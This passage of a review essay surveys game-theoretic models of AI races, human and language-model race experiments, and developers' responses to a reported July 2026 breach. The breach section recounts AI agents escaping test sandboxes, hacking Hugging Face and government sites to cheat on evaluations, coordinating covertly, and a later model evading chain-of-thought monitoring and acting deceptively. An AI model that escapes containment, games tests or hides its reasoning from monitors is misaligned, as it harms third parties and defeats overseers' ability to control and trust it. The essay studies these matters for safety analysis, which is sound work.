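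*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also gives an upper limit on the probability of disaster in every subgame perfect equilibrium. The limit requires that the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, that r is greater than α, and that safety moves at more than half the maximum speed. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. It may be able to guarantee itself more by pausing, because the rival also wants to avoid a disaster. That higher guarantee supports a still higher one at an earlier date, and no firm would accept less than the value on which the guarantees converge.

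At least one firm would abandon any path so dangerous that the firms' average payoff fell below this value. This limits the cumulative hazard by date t to at most Λ(t), so the probability of disaster by then is at most 1 − exp(−Λ(t)).

The limit is less reassuring than it sounds because, where racing is an equilibrium, it can't be lower than the risk from racing. For example, if safety moves at six tenths of the maximum speed and the hazard is 6 percent a year, the limit after ten years is 45 percent, the same risk that two racing firms would face. The limit can rule out racing only when the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

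### Hidden progress and slow news

A grim trigger works only if firms can see each other's progress, and AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden, and brings neither profit nor risk, until it deploys the system after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, pacing survives delays of up to about six years with a constant hazard of 9 percent, but only about ten months at 6 percent. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, but racing also remains an equilibrium, however short the delay.

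Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. One way is to admit an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with continuing access inside the firm. The paper suggests that an organization like METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could do this.

Delays in learning what a rival has done do more damage when a firm can't undo a decision to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. In its main model, the danger comes only from moving the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, with nobody left to race against, will prefer to stop too.

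If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, racing forever can also become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. When the danger is great, this requires a long delay. If racing leads to disaster after one year on average, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the other numbers are those in the paper's example, racing forever remains an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

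The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop immediately or never. Above 17 percent, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival is too likely to hold out. If each firm thinks its rival has an even chance of being rational, two rational firms will race forever at most about 4 percent of the time. These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is extreme.

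Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can keep firms from stopping when trust is low. If each firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being rational, stopping together is possible when the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the delay is less than about seven months.

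### A moratorium between states

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Their model from May 2026 has four variables:

- the capability gap, or how far one state is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, where the benefit of winning safely is 1;
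- technological uncertainty, σ, about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence, which makes the result of the race less predictable.

A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, there is no catastrophe. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe for both states.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82 percent but risks catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C is greater than about 1.6, so a mutual pause is then stable. If the other state is already racing, however, a state that pauses has an 18 percent chance of winning, and pausing is worthwhile only when C is above 8.9. Between 1.6 and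 8.9, each state wants to do what the other does, as in an assurance game.

In general, a mutual pause is stable when this condition holds for both states, where P is the rival's chance of winning if both pause:

C ≥ W × P × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) / 0.15 − 1

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8, because racing does less to secure victory. The threshold also falls to 0.8 if W is 0.7 and σ stays at 0.1. If W is below about 0.39, a mutual pause between evenly matched states is stable even when C is zero.

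A lead changes the result in a less obvious way. The table compares a pair of evenly matched states with a pair in which one leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. W is 1 and σ is 0.1 in both cases.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Evenly matched | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the other races |
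| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is 5, the leading state would pause whatever its rival did, because it can probably win without taking risks. Its rival knows this and prefers to pause too, so neither needs to trust the other much. When C is 2, the trailing state sees the leader's caution as a chance to overtake, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

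They argue that governments and the public increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park later that year, and 64 percent of Americans in a later poll opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence of growing concern. It tells us less about C, which compares the harm from a catastrophe with the benefit of winning, because a government could raise its estimates of both. Bessent's refusal to pause in September 2026 suggests that fear of losing to China was still strong. The model also treats each state as a single actor, although a government facing an election may care more about the next few years.

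### What a non-fatal incident would change

None of these models includes an accident that the players survive and learn from. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms know the hazard from the start, and the first disaster ends the game. The closest way to approximate the effect of an accident is to compare industries with different hazards. In the worked example, firms that thought the hazard was 4 percent a year would race. If an incident raised their estimate to 9 percent, pacing would become possible, but only if each firm expected the other to pace. At 11 percent, racing would no longer be stable.

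That comparison starts with both firms on the threshold. Firms that had been racing before the incident would be above it and might find the pause too long. If the hazard is constant, the longest pause they would accept rises from about 15 months at a hazard of 9 percent a year to 3.4 years at 50 percent. It then falls to 16 months at an extreme rate of five expected disasters a year, because firms that expect to be ruined soon have little future profit to protect.

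An incident could also change other parts of the model. If it brought more money into safety research, g would rise and less fear would be enough to sustain pacing. If it led companies to accept embedded evaluators, secret racing would become less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh find a stronger form of the same problem when the risk persists after firms stop development. A firm then goes further only if its profit would rise by more than the added annual risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing annual risk. Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent, existing systems carry a 5 percent annual risk, and another year of development would add 3 percentage points. The required gain is 0.03/0.15, or 20 percent, so a firm that would gain only 15 percent stops. If an accident reveals that the existing risk is really 20 percent, the required gain falls to 10 percent and the firm carries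 on. They call this having "nothing left to lose". An accident that shows the next generation of systems to be much more dangerous would have the opposite effect.

Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, so an incident can affect it only by changing what the states believe beforehand. If an incident persuaded them that racing carried a 30 percent risk instead of 15, with no change in how much speed racing adds, evenly matched states could sustain a mutual pause once C exceeded 0.3 instead of 1.6. The threshold for pausing alone would fall from 8.9 to 3.1, which is still high enough that a state that expected its rival to race might well keep racing.

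### Why the models disagree

Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. Abraham and colleagues model two countries deciding whether to start racing, whereas Tan's developers are already racing and assume that their opponent will keep accelerating. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down after a race has begun. Three other assumptions also matter.

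| Model | Who bears the disaster | Advantage of being ahead | What rivals can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Both developers equally | Winner takes nearly everything | Little, in the main model |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm | Very large | Not a rival's choice before making their own |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both states equally | Varies from none to everything | The capability gap, but not the rival's choice |
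| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both firms lose all future profits | Grows gradually with the lead | Speed, at once or after a delay |

All four models treat the disaster as a shared harm, so that alone can't explain why some players race and others hold back. Whether holding back reduces a player's own danger matters more. In Tan's model it doesn't, so the harm from disaster cancels out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when a leading firm slows to the speed of safety, there is no danger until its rival catches up. A private penalty would make restraint easier still, but none of the four models includes one in its main version.

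The size of the winner's advantage may matter even more. In the worked example of pacing, a firm one year of development behind the leader still earns 74 percent as much, so losing a lead is tolerable. In Tan's model, the follower gets almost nothing. The assumption that earnings fall gradually as a firm falls behind fits companies selling similar chatbots fairly well, but it would fit badly if the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting control over everyone else. A firm's view of pacing may therefore depend on how close it thinks such a system is.

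The effect of observing rivals depends on what firms can see and whether they have time to respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, but they choose their safety levels only once. Firms that can see a rival change speed and respond to it can reward the rival for holding back and punish it for speeding up. Close to the finish, a response would come too late to prevent the last-minute rush that Tan expects.

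States also need to observe each other, but for a different reason. Tan wants to change the payoffs with deposits and shared profits. Katzke and Futerman, who set out their trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue there that no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. If so, an agreement has to work by convincing each state that the other is holding back, and a penalty for cheating would add little.

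## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

The formal models assume that developers calculate what each choice would earn them and act accordingly. Real players may not, so researchers have paid people to compete in a simplified AI race and have had language models play the same game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play rival technology companies.

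### The race game

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then see what the other chose. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points that round. If both companies choose Safe, they earn 1 point each, and if both choose Unsafe, they earn 2 each. If only one chooses Unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. The company that is ahead when the race ends wins a prize of 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie. The prize is worth far more than the points a player usually collects during the race.

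A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The setback harms only the company that suffers it, and a company that loses the race faces no such risk, however often it chose Unsafe.

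Players don't know which round will be the last. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after the fifth and every later round there is a 20 percent chance that it ends. A sixth round happens with probability 0.8, a seventh with probability 0.8², and so on. The expected number of rounds after the fifth is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, so the expected length of a race is nine rounds. The instructions wrongly gave the average as ten, but the error is small, and the 173 races in the experiment lasted 9.6 rounds on average.

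The table shows what a company can expect to earn, in points, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Company | Rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

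When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a company does better with Unsafe whatever its rival does, and two reckless companies earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 percent, these two strategies form an assurance game, where each company does best by matching its rival.

Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds, which makes it hard to keep choosing Safe. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, playing one Unsafe round carries a 10 percent chance of a setback and has an expected payoff of about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that Always Safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium was for both companies to start with Safe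 and then copy each other's last move.

### How people responded to the risk

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 percent were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. A point was worth 2 pence, so winning the race was worth £2. The experiment did not include pressure from investors or the risk of losing a company.

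After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but players were not. The researchers had also predicted that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but this pick did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

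The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later. Players in it chose Unsafe more often than those in either of the other groups, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance in a regression that accounted for age, sex, nationality, attitude to risk and the link between paired players. The groups also differed in more than the size of the penalty. They played at different times and came from different places, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

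This only weakly supports the idea that a larger private penalty makes developers careful. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which players tend to imitate strategies that earn more. When players in the model respond strongly to payoffs, Unsafe choices go from very common to almost absent as the maximum risk rises past about 60 percent. A version with much more random behavior matches the real players' behavior better. People may have found the penalty too remote, since it came only at the end and only if they won. A fine soon after a careless decision could have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test one.

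### Copying a rival and falling behind

A rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player would do next. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

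Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In the most detailed regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The paper's title refers to this result, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of a rival's last move. The result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. It also does not hold among players who had just chosen Unsafe. Those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

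The regressions cannot show that a player's position or a rival's move caused the player's choice, because nobody assigned positions or moves at random. Unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who take risks in any position. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe these analyses as exploratory.

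Even so, copying a rival's restraint is the kind of response that pacing depends on.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared the human players with seven language models, each of which played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which information best predicted its later choices.

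| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single strong predictor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

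An average can describe a model's behavior poorly. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, but few of its races were close to that rate, because it chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every risk level. Gemini-3-Flash responded to the penalty much more than people did. It chose Unsafe 100 percent of the time at the lowest risk, then 72 percent and 54 percent as the risk rose.

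People also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar races and found eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 race examined fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half its races fitted none of the patterns.

Changing a short description of the company's executive in the prompt from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Simulated races between language models may therefore be better evidence of the prompt's effect than of how competition affects developers.

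Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the models. In each round, the companies share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each Safe company loses 1 point for its precautions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither shows the steady decline in safety that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict as competitors are added, but the races are a poor test of that prediction because adding companies also changes the payoffs. Five Safe companies each lose 0.2 points a round, whereas two each gain 1.

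Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, much like people who had fallen behind. GPT-5.4-nano chose it more than 80 percent of the time in every position.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17 percent of those that required calculating an expected payoff. They do not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before playing, and 27 people failed it.

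### Language models in other dilemmas

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a wider range of games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. Their benchmark, first released in February 2026, contains 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. GPT-5.1 matched the risks to six standard games, wrote a story for each match and filtered out the ones that did not fit.

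In one scenario, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons. The researchers usually had each of 15 models play both sides, and counted how often the two choices produced the highest combined payoff.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
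|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays whatever the other side does | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to yield, but disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt (assurance game) | Cooperation pays only if the other side cooperates | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option without talking | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
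| No conflict | Nothing, since this game is a check | 28 | 100% |

Overall, the models reached the best joint outcome 61 percent of the time. They did only 10 percentage points better in the assurance game, where mutual restraint is stable, than in the prisoner's dilemma. Some models did worse in the assurance game, including GPT-5.2, which scored 31 percent there and 59 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85 percent in the assurance game and 18 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. The stories differ between the games, so these figures don't isolate the effect of changing the payoffs, but they do suggest that making restraint worthwhile for both sides is often not enough to produce it.

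The results also depend on how the researchers present the choice. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected an average of about 91 percent of the time.

Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models about arrangements that might help the two sides cooperate. Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommends an action to each side, raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62 to 93 percent. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points on average. In Chicken, contracts increased the share of games ending in disaster from 6 to 38 percent, as models that predicted the other side would yield often did not yield themselves. These arrangements existed only as text in a prompt, so the results are at best a rough guide to how companies would treat a real contract.

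### Testing what happens after an accident

None of the three studies includes a setback or disaster during play. In the race game, the winner learns about a setback after the last round, when neither player has any choices left. The language models played by the same rule. Each scenario in the benchmark is a single decision, so it has no aftermath.

The studies can therefore suggest how players might behave after an accident, but they can't test it. Their findings also support different predictions. If players copy one another, a company that slows down after an accident may lead its rival to slow down too. But if players take more risks when they fall behind, a company that loses time because of an accident may rush to catch up.

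Two experiments outside the AI race tested how people cooperate when they risk a loss. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* describes a 28-day game played in groups of six. Each day, players received 100 points and decided how much to contribute to a common pot. If the group contributed fewer than 300 points, its members might lose whatever they had kept that day, but they could play again the next day. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* reports an experiment in Sweden and the Philippines that checked partway through whether players had contributed enough to avoid a loss. Before the first check, Swedish players facing a possible disaster contributed more than a control group did, while Filipino players did not. The paper suggests that people who are used to disasters may put off contributing until the threat becomes real. Neither experiment rewarded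 players for getting ahead of a rival.

Language models have played a similar game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), but the group learns only after ten rounds whether disaster has struck. The exercise in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) began with an AI crisis, but its participants played senior American officials advising on the government's response and did not run competing AI companies.

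The missing experiment would have an accident happen partway through a race, which would then continue. One version could use Fernández Domingos and Han's game with at least 15 rounds. An accident could follow any round, with a probability that depends on the players' Unsafe choices so far. Some pairs would face a private penalty, where the careless player loses their earnings, and others a shared harm, where both players lose the same amount. A control group would play without accidents.

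Players in another group would have near misses, learning that only luck prevented an accident. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organizations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. If managers treat a lucky escape as a success, a near miss could make them less careful.

Reckless players would have more accidents, so simply comparing players who had accidents with those who did not would be misleading. Researchers would need to compare players with the same record of choices, and rivals with the same record, because only chance would then determine which of them had an accident. They would also need to vary whether a company loses steps after an accident, to tell whether a player sped up because of the accident itself or because it had fallen behind.

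Researchers could tell half the players the exact probability of an accident and have the others estimate it. The first group would learn nothing new about the danger from an accident, so any change in their behavior would have to come from something else, such as alarm, lost money or distrust. Researchers could measure distrust by asking players before each round how likely their rival was to choose Safe (q in the two-firm example). The results would fit the assurance game if a shared harm slowed down only the players who trusted their rivals. If private penalties slowed down distrustful players too, that would support the case for making careless developers pay.

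Such an experiment would need at least 90 players in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point fall in Unsafe choices, judging by how much players varied in the original study. It would probably need more, because paired players influence each other.

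## What developers did after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident that happened during a race among AI developers, and the race continued afterward. OpenAI, the developer responsible, twice stopped training its most capable models and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Its main rivals kept releasing new models. The timing of these events helps to show whether the accident changed any developer's behavior, but other events in the same months could explain much of what happened.

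### The breach and its disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and it intended them to work without internet access. The models escaped the test environment and broke into other organizations' systems, mostly to look for answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

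The models were running as agents, which pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each step. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages and shared what they discovered. The cheating did not raise their scores. Most of them already had the answer OpenAI's grader checked for, but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

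Hugging Face suffered the most damage. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also got into one account on each of four other services, according to OpenAI (2026), and took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. By then it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had its own alarm on July 19, its investigators connected it to the breach the next day, and the company disclosed its role on July 21. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives then pressed for a fuller explanation, and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving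 a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the people in charge of the repair did not know about the messages. OpenAI later conceded that some of the signals should have led it to act sooner, and a month after that, on September 29, The New York Times reported on earlier internal warnings. The July 4 outage resembles the near misses that Dillon and Tinsley studied, in which an organization fixes the immediate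 fault and carries on.

### The first pause

OpenAI began responding before it had finished investigating. It withdrew the research model and restricted access to it. It also stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the affected projects one at a time to decide which could restart. On July 21 OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity."

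On August 7 OpenAI announced a second reason for caution. Tests of an unreleased model, Astra, suggested that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, classes that ability as "Critical", a level no earlier model had reached. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that Astra had taken no part in the breach.

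OpenAI disclosed the largest reported sacrifice on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and the research model had learned some of its bad habits there. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also begun monitoring more of its models' activity, and it estimated that this would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work itself.

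OpenAI had already stopped the training, so this was more than a promise. But it described the two-week pause in the past tense, so rivals may have learned its full extent only after it ended. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms hold back because they can see each other doing so. A pause disclosed afterwards can still build trust, but rivals can't respond to it while it is happening.

OpenAI published its review of the breach on August 26, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behavior the same day. Two days later OpenAI restarted the large training run, saying it had first put new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued that a pause should last until a developer meets a reasonable safety standard, however long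 that takes (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By her reasoning, the quick restart was acceptable if the new requirements were good enough. An escape in September showed that at least one of OpenAI's controls was inadequate.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 44 days after disclosing its part in the breach. The model's training run was the company's largest yet and used more than 100,000 specialized chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

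By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have Critical cyber capabilities. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it added protections, and initially offered the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the breach, in which models faced very hard tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

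Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The 56 percent comparison measured what the models did, so it doesn't depend on reading their reasoning. But OpenAI's main way of catching bad behavior in untested situations had become less reliable.

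OpenAI therefore took real precautions but still released a model that was more capable and harder to monitor than the one before. It would probably have launched Astra sooner and with fewer restrictions if it had cared only about speed. Putting safety first might have meant waiting until it could monitor Astra at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The second pause and a shelved model

On September 20, less than a month after the large run restarted, another internal research model reached the internet during training. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web to search, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help with a question. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet when it made its safety case, the argument for why the training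 was safe.

OpenAI detected this escape much faster than the first. In July, its own alarm came eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. In September, the alarm came within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In August, OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was one of those, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

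OpenAI first stopped only the affected run, then extended the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models and to most other work in which those models used tools. The pause ended on October 1. It is usually counted as 11 days, though the wider stoppage may have been a few days shorter. The model that escaped did not resume training, and OpenAI planned to start again with a new run. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

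The wider pause became public within hours of several other disclosures. OpenAI's agents had used access keys found online to obtain Census Bureau data, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. An internal model had also published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Days earlier, it had emerged that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June. The Australian authorities did not hear of it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had made a failed attempt on a US Education Department site. OpenAI did not confirm this.

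These incidents show that the Hugging Face breach was part of a wider problem, and that OpenAI was slow to tell at least one of those affected. Some of the incidents happened before the first pause, so they aren't evidence that it failed. Anthropic had a similar problem, and admitted that its agents had hacked three organizations. TechSpot describes this as an escape from a test environment, but Axios reports that the agents did not technically escape, because Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access.

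Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

Shelving the model is stronger evidence of restraint than a short delay in training, because OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product. But it is weaker evidence that OpenAI acted against its commercial interests, since business customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A company with no concern for public safety might also have shelved it.

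### The November safeguards

OpenAI described its new controls on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most capable models without access to the live internet. It also uses separate virtual machines for each job and has its strongest models look for ways out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors all internal use of its models with tools, and most other use.

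A central system called Control Room addresses the September failure. It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down, according to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The computers that run the models enforce the order directly, so research teams don't have to build their own shutdown mechanisms. OpenAI still accepted that a more capable model might get through all these barriers.

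The company had also changed the conditions for starting a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Such a requirement could have a more lasting effect than a two-week pause, since it would apply to every later run. But OpenAI was still working out the framework and would judge its own compliance. It could also drop the requirement, as Anthropic had dropped a similar commitment in February 2026.

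Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The policy that replaced this promise warned that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe," according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Developers in Tan's model race for the same reason, since each believes that its own system would be safer than a rival's.

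### Whether rivals slowed down

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic said in a report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Both companies had slowed some releases or offered models to selected partners first, but Axios wrote that "neither is stopping." When OpenAI launched Astra in September, Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models the same week.

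The releases continued through the autumn. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The table lists the main releases alongside OpenAI's pauses.

| Period in 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Late July and August | Pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run until August 28 | Anthropic says that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
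| Early September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Google and Meta update their leading models |
| September 20 to October 1 | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Google begins its run of four releases at about the end of this period |
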